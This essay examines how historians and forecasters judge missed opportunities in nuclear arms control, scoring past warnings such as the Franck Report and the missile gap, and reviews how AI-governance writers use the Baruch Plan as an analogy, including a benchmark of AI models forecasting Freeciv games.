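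Experts who were comfortable with complexity were more susceptible, even though the same kind of expert is better at predicting the future. Tetlock collected nearly 30,000 forecasts from experts in tournaments during the 1980s and 1990s. Those who explained everything by one big idea did no better than random guessing, while those who drew on many ideas showed modest foresight (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, *Predicting the Past*, 2025).

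Adding detail can raise or lower how likely a missed opportunity seems, depending on what the historian lists. If the list contains ways the arms race might have been stopped, such as Bohr's approach to Stalin, the hydrogen bomb pledge or a settlement in 1953, the historian adds their chances together, and each chance seems larger when described in detail. If it contains conditions that a particular treaty had to meet, the historian multiplies their chances, so slightly too much caution about each one makes the result far too low. The five-link method has this second weakness. One check is to estimate the chance of a treaty and the chance of no treaty separately, in equal detail, and see whether they add up to 100%. If they come to 130%, at least one of the estimates is too high.

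### What looked important in the cables

Diplomats often missed crucial developments and gave high importance to events that mattered little in hindsight, according to *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* (Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock, 2021). The paper is summarising a study by Joseph Risi and four colleagues of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s. They estimated how important each cable seemed at the time, and compared this with whether the department's historians later chose it for their published record of American foreign policy.

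Historic events are hard to recognize in advance partly because they are rare. Suppose that one diplomatic cable in a thousand concerns something that will prove historic, and that diplomats flag half of those cables and 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 cables, they would flag 50 of the 100 historic ones and 999 others. Fewer than one in twenty flagged cables would prove historic, even though the diplomats had judged 99% of the ordinary ones correctly.

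The historians relied on hindsight in making their selection, and a cable can matter without appearing in a published volume. Even so, the study is a reason to give little weight to a diplomat's remark that a moment was decisive. Bush's 1952 plea to postpone the hydrogen bomb test now looks like foresight partly because historians went looking for it.

### Turning points that changed little

Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock could not say what would have happened if the past had been different, so they asked how much a different past would change experts' views of the present and the future. They studied the decline in relations between the United States and China, which American analysts blame on a long list of past decisions.

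They worked in four steps.

1. They interviewed 15 experts, read many more, and sorted the opinions into four schools according to how aggressive and how capable each thought China was.
2. They turned each school's views into probabilities. Members of the most worried school, for example, were 80% confident that China was aggressive.
3. They estimated how likely each school thought five possible futures were, among them a Chinese military attack within ten years and cooperation that benefited both countries. This made 20 forecasts.
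4. They changed the past in four ways and worked out how each school's forecasts should move, which gave 80 new forecasts. In the altered pasts, the United States pressed Taiwan more consistently to arm, took a harder line in a dispute over a reef in the South China Sea, stayed in a Pacific trade agreement, or never invaded Afghanistan and Iraq.

The estimates hardly changed. If Taiwan had armed more heavily, the most worried school's estimate of the chance of a Chinese attack would have fallen only from 39% to 32%. Without the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the estimated chance that China would try to seize Taiwan fell by three percentage points. No event that had seemed likely became unlikely, and nearly all the changes were within the margin of error of the original forecasts.

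A small example reproduces the Taiwan figures and shows how this can happen. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that China is aggressive, and puts the chance of an attack at 45% if it is and 15% if it isn't. The overall chance is then 39% (80% of 45% plus 20% of 15%). If a different past would cut the analyst's confidence that China is aggressive to 57%, a large change, the chance of an attack would fall only to 32%. This is because even an aggressive China probably would not attack, and a less aggressive one still might.

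Scoblic and colleagues call the work a pilot and offer five possible explanations for the result. The method may be worthless, because it attaches numbers to vague opinions. They may have misread the experts, since they estimated the probabilities from interviews and writings instead of asking the experts for them. They may have picked the wrong events, leaving out, for instance, China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The experts might reject conclusions that follow from their own stated beliefs, because people are inconsistent. Or the supposed turning points may have mattered little.

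They lean towards the last explanation, and argue that if the chosen events were obviously minor, nobody would have quarrelled over them. That is a fair reply to critics who say they picked the wrong events, but it does not address a problem with the design. In their method, a changed past affects the forecasts by changing what analysts think of China's intentions and capabilities. A better-armed Taiwan might also deter an attack directly, by raising the losses China would suffer, whatever China wanted. If the model left that out, it would understate the effect of arming Taiwan. The study also measures what analysts believe, so it cannot show what China would have done.

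The distinction between a wrong decision and one that changed the outcome is still useful for arms control. Scoblic and colleagues quote the former diplomat James Steinberg, who asked of American policy towards China, "even if decisions were wrong, were they consequentially wrong?" The Western governments were probably wrong to adjourn the disarmament talks in May 1955, but that doesn't show that a few more weeks of talks would have changed anything. People who are angry about the decision find it hard to ask whether they would have. Scoblic and colleagues cite two psychological reasons for this. People who imagine a better past tend to undo the blunders that stand out, and they favour alternatives that justify the policies they already support.

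### Worlds that can run twice

Researchers can rerun a computer game, but not the events of 1955. They can save the game at some point, change one thing in a copy, and let the copy play on to get a correct answer about what would have happened.

IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a programme called FOCUS to test how well people judge what would have happened. When intelligence agencies review their failures, they conclude that a different method would have prevented them, which is a counterfactual claim. IARPA's announcement of the programme, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, noted that little research had measured whether such conclusions were accurate. Hundreds of people then made predictions about altered simulations. They included some of the superforecasters, volunteers who had beaten other forecasters in an earlier tournament,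 according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes one group's experiment, in which participants spent an hour learning one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi, and three hours learning a method of analysis. They then worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about altered games. They studied what had happened in the original game, listed at least five causes of the outcome, made a forecast, discussed it with their teammates and revised it.

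The researchers compared ways of combining the three members' answers. Averaging in each person's earlier forecast along with the final one worked best, cutting the error score by 0.0066 compared with a plain average. Giving more weight to people who were more accurate about what had actually happened made the combined answer slightly worse, by 0.0019, and giving more weight to those their teammates trusted made it worse by 0.0034.

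These differences are tiny, and the participants were not historians. But the results give no evidence that people who know more about what happened are better at judging what would have happened. IARPA says that FOCUS helped analysts answer such questions correctly, though its public summary gives no figures. Scoblic and two colleagues say that research in simulated worlds has reinforced earlier evidence that the best forecasters can assign well-judged probabilities to events. Tetlock, one of those colleagues, helped lead the superforecasters' team.

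### AI forecasters in a strategy game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses the same idea to test AI models. Its worlds come from Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, develop technology, negotiate and fight. A model reads a report on the game after 60 turns and predicts what will have happened 30 to 210 turns later, for instance whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities. The game's later turns then show whether the prediction was right. The main test put 4,655 yes-or-no questions to 30 models.

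Lee and colleagues score each forecast by squaring the gap between it and the result, so a 70% forecast for something that happens scores 0.09, and lower scores are better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Nine models they examined closely scored between 0.220 and 0.313, so some did worse than always answering 50%. The average score worsened from 0.205 for the nearest questions to 0.264 for the most distant. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so the errors came from forecasting.

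For the counterfactual test, the researchers took a saved game and either switched one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold. They told the models about the change and scored their new forecasts against the altered game. All nine models scored better than their original forecasts would have, but only by 0.013 to 0.062.

A separate check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, was less encouraging. It scored 0.169 on the ordinary questions (lower is better) and 0.165 when the researchers added an "if" clause that changed nothing. When the clause did change the government, the score rose to 0.360, much worse than answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the content of the change, and not just the word "if", affected the forecasts. It also shows that a model that is good at forecasting the world it has read about can still do badly on a slightly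 different one.

People found the task hard too. Ten volunteers answered 24 questions, and their average forecast scored 0.154 on a different scale, about the same as the 0.152 for spreading the probability evenly over every answer. Ten people are too few to show much about human ability. Most of the AI models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### How far a game resembles a negotiation

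Freeciv looks more like international politics than Hanabi does, but the resemblance to a disputed treaty is weak where it matters.

| | FOCUS games | ForecastBench-Sim | A verdict on a 1955 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the judge know the original ending? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What changes? | A condition that the organisers set | Government or gold | What leaders wanted or believed |
| What guides the players? | Rules of the simulation | Fixed rules and scripted opponents | Motives that they often hid |
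| Where does the answer come from? | The altered game | The altered game | Nowhere |

FOCUS is a closer test of historians' judgement than ForecastBench-Sim, because historians know how events turned out. A model in ForecastBench-Sim forecasts under a stated condition without knowing any outcome. Adding 500 gold is also a much clearer change than "Stalin trusted Truman", which could mean many things. Lee and colleagues warn that skill against scripted opponents may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.

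Models' rankings in the game agree moderately with their rankings on real-world questions. The correlation across 30 models is 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That figure covers ordinary forecasts, but nobody can calculate one for real counterfactuals, because there are no answers to check against.

A more realistic simulation would not entirely solve this. Lee and colleagues suggest adding worlds in which software agents respond to social pressure. Someone could build a simulated Khrushchev that way, but they would first have to decide how much he feared inspectors, and historians disagree about that. The simulation would show what follows from one side's theory, which is useful, but not that the theory was true.

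### How much trust a verdict deserves

Historians can test part of a missed-opportunity claim against real events, because some of the missing facts are in closed archives. Gill, Trachtenberg, Tetlock and colleagues propose that historians predict what unseen documents will show, state their confidence, and be scored when the files open. They call these predictions retrodictions. In one of their examples, a historian had concluded that the quarrel over Britain's First World War debts to the United States effectively ended in 1940, but documents found later showed that it troubled relations for decades.

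A historian who thinks Khrushchev would have accepted five inspections in early 1963 could give a 70% chance that the Soviet leadership's records contain an instruction to accept more than three. A sceptic might say 30%. If the instruction turned up, the historian's squared error would be 0.09 and the sceptic's 0.49, with lower scores being better. One bet would prove little, but fifty would begin to show whose judgement to trust. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that rival schools of thought agree on their bets in advance, so that the losers cannot explain the result away.

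Retrodiction could test claims about what each government privately wanted, but not whether a treaty would have lasted. Gill and colleagues also warn against assuming that historians will do well at it, since experts in other fields often don't. In one exercise, social scientists predicted how depression, prejudice and political polarisation would change in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and did no better than ordinary Americans.

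Trachtenberg's own case against an arms control deal under Eisenhower would be a good candidate for this test. It rests on a general theory, as did the arguments Tetlock's experts used to dismiss near misses. A historian can more safely rule out a chance by citing a particular record, such as Radford's stated preference for continuing the arms race. Even then, the historian can rule out only the bargains that the record's author had the power to block.

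A judgment that a missed opportunity was real deserves less trust than a judgment that it was not, because every step in the argument has to be right and at least one step always concerns events that never happened. A historian's estimate of "one in five" is best read as "unlikely, but I could be wrong by a factor of two".

AI models' judgements have a further weakness, because the models were trained on published histories that include both the outcomes and the arguments of campaigners and critics. Gill and colleagues note that averaging many independent estimates usually improves accuracy, because the errors cancel out. But five models trained on much the same books do not give independent estimates, and their agreement may only reflect which historians wrote the most. Organisers of a retrodiction contest could test models fairly by asking them and historians the same questions about documents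 that an archive released after the models' training ended. A good record would justify some trust in a model's judgements about what governments privately wanted, but none in its judgements about how long their treaty would have lasted.

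## How have past warnings of a closing window turned out?

We can check a dated warning once the date has passed, whereas we can't check what a treaty signed in 1955 would have achieved. Since 1945 scientists, politicians and generals have often warned that only a few years remained to control nuclear weapons or escape some danger that came with them. The people who gave five of the eight warnings below wanted an agreement before it was too late. The other three were predictions that the Soviet Union would soon be strong enough to attack, and served as arguments for more weapons.

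Past warnings are best judged by what people wrote at the time, because people remember their own forecasts badly. In 1953, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell denied that he had ever supported a preventive atomic war against the Soviet Union. A year later, Walter Marseille published a letter that Russell had sent him in May 1948 (catalogued by the Russell archive as *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*). In it, Russell wrote that communism "must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) reports that Russell said he had forgotten the letter.

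### While only one side had the bomb

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists on the bomb project in Chicago sent the Secretary of War the Franck Report (1945), named after their chairman, the physicist James Franck. They wrote that an arms race would start no later than the morning after the United States showed that it had the bomb. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even. The scientists urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other nations on a desert or barren island, then offer to renounce it if those nations accepted international control.

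The report was right about the head start, since the first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. But the Soviet Union did not draw even with the United States until about 1970. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) calls the report prescient, which is fair as far as the head start goes.

The remedy is harder to judge because nobody tried it. The scientists thought that only a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, could prevent an agreement, but Stalin's files do not support this. They also recognized that any demonstration of the bomb, even on an empty island, would give the race a flying start unless an agreement followed at once. If the prospects for agreement were poor, they wrote, the United States had every reason to delay the race as long as possible, which argued for keeping the bomb hidden. The same deadline could therefore be used to argue for revealing the bomb or for hiding it, depending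 on what one thought of Moscow. If control failed altogether, the only protection they could see was to scatter American industry and the populations of the big cities. The country dispersed them far less than the scientists had in mind, and no attack came.

By 1947 the disagreement over remedies was public. Albert Einstein, in *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), argued that the United States would lose greatly without an agreement once another country could make bombs in quantity. He criticised it for refusing to outlaw the bomb while no other country had one. Russell wanted to use the American monopoly as a threat. He said that countries favouring international control should form an alliance and tell the Soviet Union to join or face war. He argued that a war fought soon might be over quickly, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs yet.

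Perkins shows that Russell's public advice was nearly always conditional, and that until 1947 he expected Moscow to give way. By the spring of 1948 he no longer expected this, so by his own reckoning, recommending the threat had come to mean recommending war.

Russell judged the deadline better than the professionals he consulted. Strategists had told him that the West should wait, because in a few years it would be stronger and the Russians would still have no bomb. The Soviet test came less than sixteen months after he passed this on to Marseille. But he was wrong about what would follow. In March 1947 he had told radio listeners that people must accept a new political and military order within a few years or expect worldwide disaster, according to a press report, *Britain Would Be Battleground in Atom Warfare*. In 1951, with the monopoly gone, he predicted that the century would end with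 human life extinct, a return to barbarism, or a single world government. None of these happened, though he had allowed for "something quite unforeseeable".

His remedy also looks bad given what he knew in 1948. He thought the Russians would fight. Strategists had told him that neither air power nor atomic bombs could then stop them from overrunning Western Europe, and he wrote that an invaded Western Europe would be "lost to civilization for centuries". He proposed accepting that risk immediately to avoid a war that might come later and, as of 2026, has not happened.

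### Was time on the West's side in 1955?

In the weeks before the Geneva summit, some American critics said that negotiations were premature because Western strength was rising. The New Republic (1955) replied that the West's relative strength could instead fall. It argued that Western armies had levelled off well below those of the Russians and Chinese, and that twelve new German divisions would not close the gap. As Soviet bomb production grew, it expected the two nuclear stockpiles to cancel each other out and small allies to drift towards neutrality. The magazine urged the leaders at Geneva to open negotiations on the Soviet programme of 10 May and have experts work out the details. It put Soviet forces at 4.5 million men and American forces at 3.2 million. Under the Soviet plan, each country would have cut its forces halfway to the ceiling of 1.5 million within a year, which would have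 halved the Soviet lead to 650,000.

The Quantico panel, whose work led to Open Skies, warned that the American lead might be gone within five years. But the United States was still well ahead in long-range nuclear weapons in 1961, so on that point the critics who expected Western strength to hold up were closer to the truth.

Waiting did not bring a better bargain, but an agreement was still possible after the American lead was gone. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on strategic missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of launchers. Both sides of the 1955 argument assumed that the West would get the best terms when it was strongest. If Trachtenberg is right that Moscow would never have signed an agreement that fixed it in second place, a large American lead was an obstacle to limits on weapons, and a warning that the lead was about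 to shrink was no reason to hurry.

### Three dates for a Soviet attack

After the Soviet test of 1949, American intelligence tried to predict the "moment of maximum danger", when the Soviet Union would be strong enough to risk a surprise attack. *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013), a Wilson Quarterly summary of research by the historian Matthew Connelly and his students, reports that after China entered the Korean War in late 1950, the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, thought that moment was only eight months away. He and others talked of striking first. The government chose a huge military build-up instead, and the eight months passed without an attack.

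The next alarm was the "missile gap". In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a committee reporting to Eisenhower warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. It called for more missiles, better protection for the bombers and a national programme of fallout shelters. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 campaign. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for long-range missiles. Earlier estimates had allowed for hundreds, but the United States was actually ahead.

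In the late 1970s Paul Nitze and other opponents of the SALT II treaty warned of a "window of vulnerability", saying that by the early 1980s a Soviet first strike could destroy nearly all the American missiles in silos. They wanted the Senate to reject the treaty and the Air Force to get a new missile, the MX, that could move between shelters. The Senate never voted on the treaty, but the Reagan administration gave up the plan to move the missiles, and in 1983 a presidential commission recommended putting the MX in the silos that were supposed to be vulnerable. No attack came. The warning had left out the American warheads at sea and overestimated the accuracy of the Soviet ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the window was a purely Western idea and that nobody could cite a Soviet authority for it.

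The people who gave these warnings assumed that a state with a temporary military advantage will use it. In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Lebow doubted that states really do this. The early nuclear age supports him. The United States had a monopoly, secret plans for a surprise attack, and a famous philosopher urging it to issue an ultimatum, but it let the monopoly lapse. In 1953 Eisenhower had three teams of experts argue for rival strategies and concluded that preventive war was out of the question. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the opened Soviet archives held no plans for a surprise attack on the United States. Soviet planners had assumed that the Americans would start the war.

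Paul (1995) collects evidence on the other side in *Time Pressure and War Initiation*. Japan attacked Russia in 1904, when it had seven modern battleships and expected Russia to have at least twelve in the Pacific by the following year. In July 1941 the head of the Japanese navy, Osami Nagano, told his colleagues that the chance of beating the United States would shrink over time. Pakistan in 1965 and Egypt in 1973 also went to war believing that their military position was as good as it would get.

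Paul's cases show that some governments go to war because a window is closing, but not how often, since nearly all of them are wars that happened. One exception is Pakistan in 1962, which had an opening while India was fighting China but held back because Kennedy objected. A study of such non-events might find many more. The cases are also a weak guide to the Cold War. Egypt in 1973 and Argentina, which invaded the British-held Falkland Islands in 1982, attacked countries that had or probably had nuclear weapons. But each wanted only limited territory it regarded as its own, and neither attempted anything like a surprise strike on a superpower.

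### Explosions by 1970 and twenty nuclear powers by 1975

In 1960 the English novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was a "certainty" that some nuclear weapons would go off within ten years unless the powers accepted limits on their weapons, beginning with an end to testing. Mueller (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, cites his warning as one of many about nuclear disasters that never happened, and concludes that either humanity has been extremely lucky or people have overstated the risks.

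No nuclear bomb exploded by accident or in war in those ten years. There were accidents, including the crashes of American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in North Carolina in 1961, Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. In Spain and Greenland, the conventional explosive in some of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium. Nina Tannenwald, replying to Mueller, argues that enough near misses have occurred to show that the danger is real.

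If Snow's "certainty" means a 99% chance within ten years, it implies a risk of about 37% a year, which the 1960s alone all but rule out. At a risk of 5% a year, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without a nuclear explosion, apart from tests and the two bombs dropped on Japan, would be under 2%. At 1% a year, it would be 44%. The record therefore counts heavily against Snow, but it can't show whether the danger was slight, as Mueller argues, or whether the world has run a 1% risk every year and been somewhat lucky.

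As a candidate in 1960, Kennedy said that ten, fifteen or twenty countries might have a nuclear capability by the 1964 election. In March 1963, with the test-ban talks stuck over inspections, he warned that unless they succeeded there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Future That Never Came* recalls that the spread of the bomb to many countries once seemed a foregone conclusion. By 1975 six countries had exploded a nuclear device, and Israel was widely thought to have the bomb without having tested it.

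### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Kennedy's numbers may have been too high from the start, or governments may have kept them from coming true by acting on such fears and signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Any warning that people take seriously is hard to check for this reason. Before the 1991 Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush reportedly told his top general, Colin Powell, that there was no time politically to contain Iraq by economic and military pressure. Because Bush went to war, nobody found out whether his coalition would have lasted.

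The absence of disaster is weaker evidence against a warning if people acted on it, as an invented example shows. In this example, a warning has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, disaster follows 90% of the time when nobody acts and 30% of the time when people do. If it is false, no disaster follows either way. When everyone ignores the warning and no disaster follows, the chance that it was true falls from 50% to 9%. When people act and no disaster follows, the chance falls only to 41%.

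One way to judge a past warning can be to check whether the cause of the danger existed before anyone acted. The missile gap warning fails this test because the Soviet force was already tiny when the American build-up began to take effect. Vandenberg's warning fails too, since the Soviet Union apparently had no plan that needed deterring.

Kennedy's 1960 forecast of nuclear spread ran to November 1964, before treaties could have had much effect. That month there were five nuclear powers, the Partial Test Ban Treaty was about a year old and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not exist. The bomb had spread much more slowly than he feared, with little help from treaties. Mueller argues that nuclear weapons are difficult, expensive and provocative to acquire, so dozens of countries considered them but very few went ahead. This probably explains most of Kennedy's error, though the treaties may have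 kept the number down after 1968.

In *'General, I Have Fought Just as Many Nuclear Wars as You Have'*, Kaufman, Paine and colleagues in Connelly's group (2012) argue more broadly that imagining nuclear war, in forecasts, simulations and war games, helped to prevent it. After one exercise about a crisis over Berlin, the American players realised that they would not be willing to fight for the city. This plausibly explains why leaders were cautious, but it doesn't show that any particular date was right. Fear of nuclear war would have restrained Eisenhower whether the moment of maximum danger was eight months away or eight years. The forecasts also did harm, as Connelly and his students concede, by helping to justify a huge arsenal on hair-trigger alert. Some directly served the interests of the people who made them. Once the Strategic Air Command was in charge of the national plan for nuclear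 war, its simulations found new weaknesses in the Navy's carriers and submarines, which strengthened the case for more bombers.

| Warning | Did governments follow the advice? | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 1945: rivals catch up in 3–4 years and draw even in 8–10 | No | Soviet bomb in 4 years, rough equality in about 25 | Right about the first deadline, remedy untested |
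| Russell, 1945–48: force the issue before Moscow has the bomb, or face ruin | No | The monopoly ended in 1949, and no great war followed | Right about the deadline, wrong about the remedy |
| Vandenberg, 1950: greatest danger in eight months | They built up forces but did not strike first | No attack, and no sign of a plan for one | Wrong |
| The New Republic, 1955: Western strength may be falling, so negotiate | Only briefly | The lead lasted into the 1960s, and treaties came after it had gone | Wrong about the urgency |
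| Missile gap, 1957–60: bombers at risk by 1959 | In part | The United States was ahead | Wrong |
| Snow, 1960: bombs go off by 1970 without an agreement | In part | None did | Wrong as a certainty |
| Kennedy, 1963: 15–20 nuclear powers by 1975 | In part | Six or seven | Too high, and treaties may have helped |
| Window of vulnerability, late 1970s: silos open to attack by the early 1980s | Mostly not | No attack | Wrong |

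The two warnings with accurate deadlines were about how soon a determined government could copy an existing bomb. Snow recalled in The Spectator in 1954 that after Hiroshima, scientists expected both halves of the world to own many bombs within fifteen years, which also happened. The missile-gap and Kennedy forecasts were also about what countries could build, but they failed because most of those countries chose not to build as fast as they could, or at all.

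### Why eight warnings give no hit rate

Two of the eight deadlines were accurate, but that 25% success rate is meaningless because the list contains only warnings that people still remember. Historians remember the Franck Report because it came true, and they would pay it little attention if the first Soviet test had come in 1965. Mueller collected failed forecasts to argue that fear of nuclear weapons has done more harm than the weapons. The success rate would be close to zero in a list drawn from Mueller's article and close to 100% in one drawn from admirers of the Chicago scientists.

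It is also unclear what counts as one warning. Perkins finds more than a dozen public statements by Russell about Russia and war between 1945 and 1948. If each counted separately, warnings with the right deadline would outnumber the rest. The warnings also influenced one another. In the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, the historian Francis Gavin describes a body of strategic theory, built largely by deduction, that has dominated thinking about nuclear weapons almost since 1945. Forecasters who reason from the same theory tend to make the same mistakes, so three false alarms about a Soviet attack are weaker evidence than three independent mistakes would be.

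To sample past warnings fairly, researchers would choose their sources in advance. They could take every article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and every speech in Congress between 1945 and 1990 that gave a date by which something had to happen. One group would record the prediction, the deadline and the action urged, knowing as little as possible about the outcome. Another group would then record what happened and whether anyone had followed the advice.

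The sample should include reassurances as well as warnings, because a study of warnings alone would count the errors of people who raised alarms but not those of people who urged calm. General Groves's estimate that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb was a worse error than anything in the Franck Report, and so was the strategists' advice to Russell that the West could safely wait.

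Judging past warnings also requires something to compare them with. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow reports that great powers were at war for 95% of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71% of the eighteenth and 29% of the years from 1815 to 1914. Someone who predicted every year that great powers would be at war would have been right far more often in the first period than in the last, without being any more skilled. A warning deserves credit only if it was more accurate than a guess based on how often such events had been happening.

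Finally, eight warnings are too few to estimate the rate reliably. Even if they had been a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 65%. To estimate a rate of around 25% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about seventy independent warnings, and more if they wanted to separate the ones governments heeded from the ones they ignored.

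## What do AI strategists take from these cases, and which windows do they say are closing?

Most people who mention the Baruch Plan in arguments about AI look to it for advice, but they disagree about why it failed and so draw different lessons. They also disagree about whether nuclear history is any guide. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular uses of AI. Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, cite nuclear weapons as a global risk that governments have managed before. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü used to run the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons.

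### What 43 studies do with nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Some study the 1940s, when scientists and officials first tried to control nuclear technology. Others draw on Cold War strategy, on treaties and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, or on the domestic regulation of nuclear power. The earlier works mostly looked at the 1940s, while newer ones tend to look at the later treaties and agencies. Hatz suspects that AI is changing so fast that the most relevant comparison may shift before researchers finish studying it.

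Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful despite their large differences, because authors use the comparison in ways that don't require the two to be very similar. They borrow concepts, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did when they turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which each power could sabotage the other's bid for superintelligence. They take warnings from failed policies. And they point to the radical proposals of the 1940s to make radical proposals today seem less strange. But the conclusion follows partly from the sample, since Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and a scholar who thinks the comparison worthless is unlikely to write such a work.

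AI strategists can borrow a concept from arms control history, or show that serious people once proposed to put all uranium mines under the United Nations, whether or not an opportunity was missed. But a warning drawn from that history depends on why the effort failed. If the Baruch Plan failed because it was unfair to Moscow, a fairer plan for AI has a better chance. If it failed because Stalin wanted a bomb on any terms, fairness would not have saved it, and AI strategists should worry more about what Beijing and Washington each want.

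Hatz also finds in this literature the idea that a transformative technology can open a brief window in which ambitious proposals become politically viable. Most of the evidence comes from *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1943 to 1951 by Zaidi and Dafoe (2021). They found that radical schemes can win serious discussion, and even become official policy, when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is in crisis. The Acheson-Lilienthal report supports this finding well, as it became the basis of American policy within months. But the window was only for making proposals, since one country can adopt a proposal as official policy without bringing the other any closer to accepting it.

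### Opposite lessons from one failed plan

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one of its causes would not have prevented it. The American plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, which gave Washington what they call a hidden veto, because the Americans could learn where the Soviet uranium was and then walk away, having given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and its secret scientific progress, and that under the plan it had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine an inspection scheme that would have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its existence. They think better policymaking would probably not have been enough, and that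 only radically different circumstances might have led to control.

The blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. One of its lessons for AI is that a few small changes to history could have avoided a lot of existential risk, though it does not say which ones.

The two are closer than they look. Zaidi and Dafoe's distant counterfactuals include Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, after which, one historian has speculated, his successors might have been more accommodating. A death from illness is a small change to history, though nobody can trace its effects. The other changes on their list are much larger, including equal military power on both sides and a successful American attack on the Soviet bomb programme. An AI strategist who thinks the outcome depended entirely on one man should look at who governs and when they leave,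 while one who thinks the obstacles were structural should look at inspection.

Strategists have also drawn opposite recommendations about what to build from the same evidence. Hatz reports that Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control because new technologies may need solutions of that scope. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead to look just as unfair to its rivals. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* takes the failure as a sign that one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than an agency with limited, targeted powers.

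Campaigners tend to keep the goal of international control but propose a different way to reach it. *Cold War to Code War* (2024), by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, blames the Baruch Plan's failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It calls the loss of sovereignty in arms control "largely symbolic" and wants to make it less painful by building trust first, as it thinks the SALT agreements of the 1970s did. Neither point fits the record well. Gromyko attacked the proposal for an international authority to own mines and plants on Soviet soil, which was not a symbolic loss to him. And SALT succeeded partly because satellites could already count missile silos, so the two powers needed less trust than before. ControlAI also counts the removal of the veto among the plan's strengths, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value.

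Guerreschi draws the most optimistic lesson. He thinks a better method of treaty-making and the right president could produce a successor to the plan, and he wants to persuade Trump that he can "succeed where Truman failed". This lesson holds only if Truman failed because of his leadership or method, and most of the archival evidence about Stalin counts against that.

On the whole, the more Soviet evidence these authors use, the less they think was possible in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe cite David Holloway's work on Stalin's cables, as well as Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, historians who studied both governments. They warn that they concentrate on the Americans because historical work on the Soviet Union is relatively sparse. Neither Guerreschi's post nor ControlAI's cites any historian of Soviet policy. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the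 research organisation RAND, omits the Baruch Plan from its account of nuclear technology, which moves from the American monopoly to the later efforts against proliferation.

### How AI now differs from the atom in 1946

| | Atomic weapons, 1946 | AI, late 2026 | Effect on a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the technology | One government | Companies in at least two rival countries | Neither side has to disarm alone |
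| Who owns the plants | The state | Private firms | Each government must first control its own industry |
| What inspectors can count | Uranium and the plants that process it | Advanced chips and data centres | Possible for now |
| What is easy to copy | Some knowledge, not the material | The finished model | Possession is hard to reverse |
| Gain from having more | Levels off once each side can strike back | No obvious limit | Harder to agree where to stop |
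| Shared fear | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No comparable event | Less pressure on leaders |

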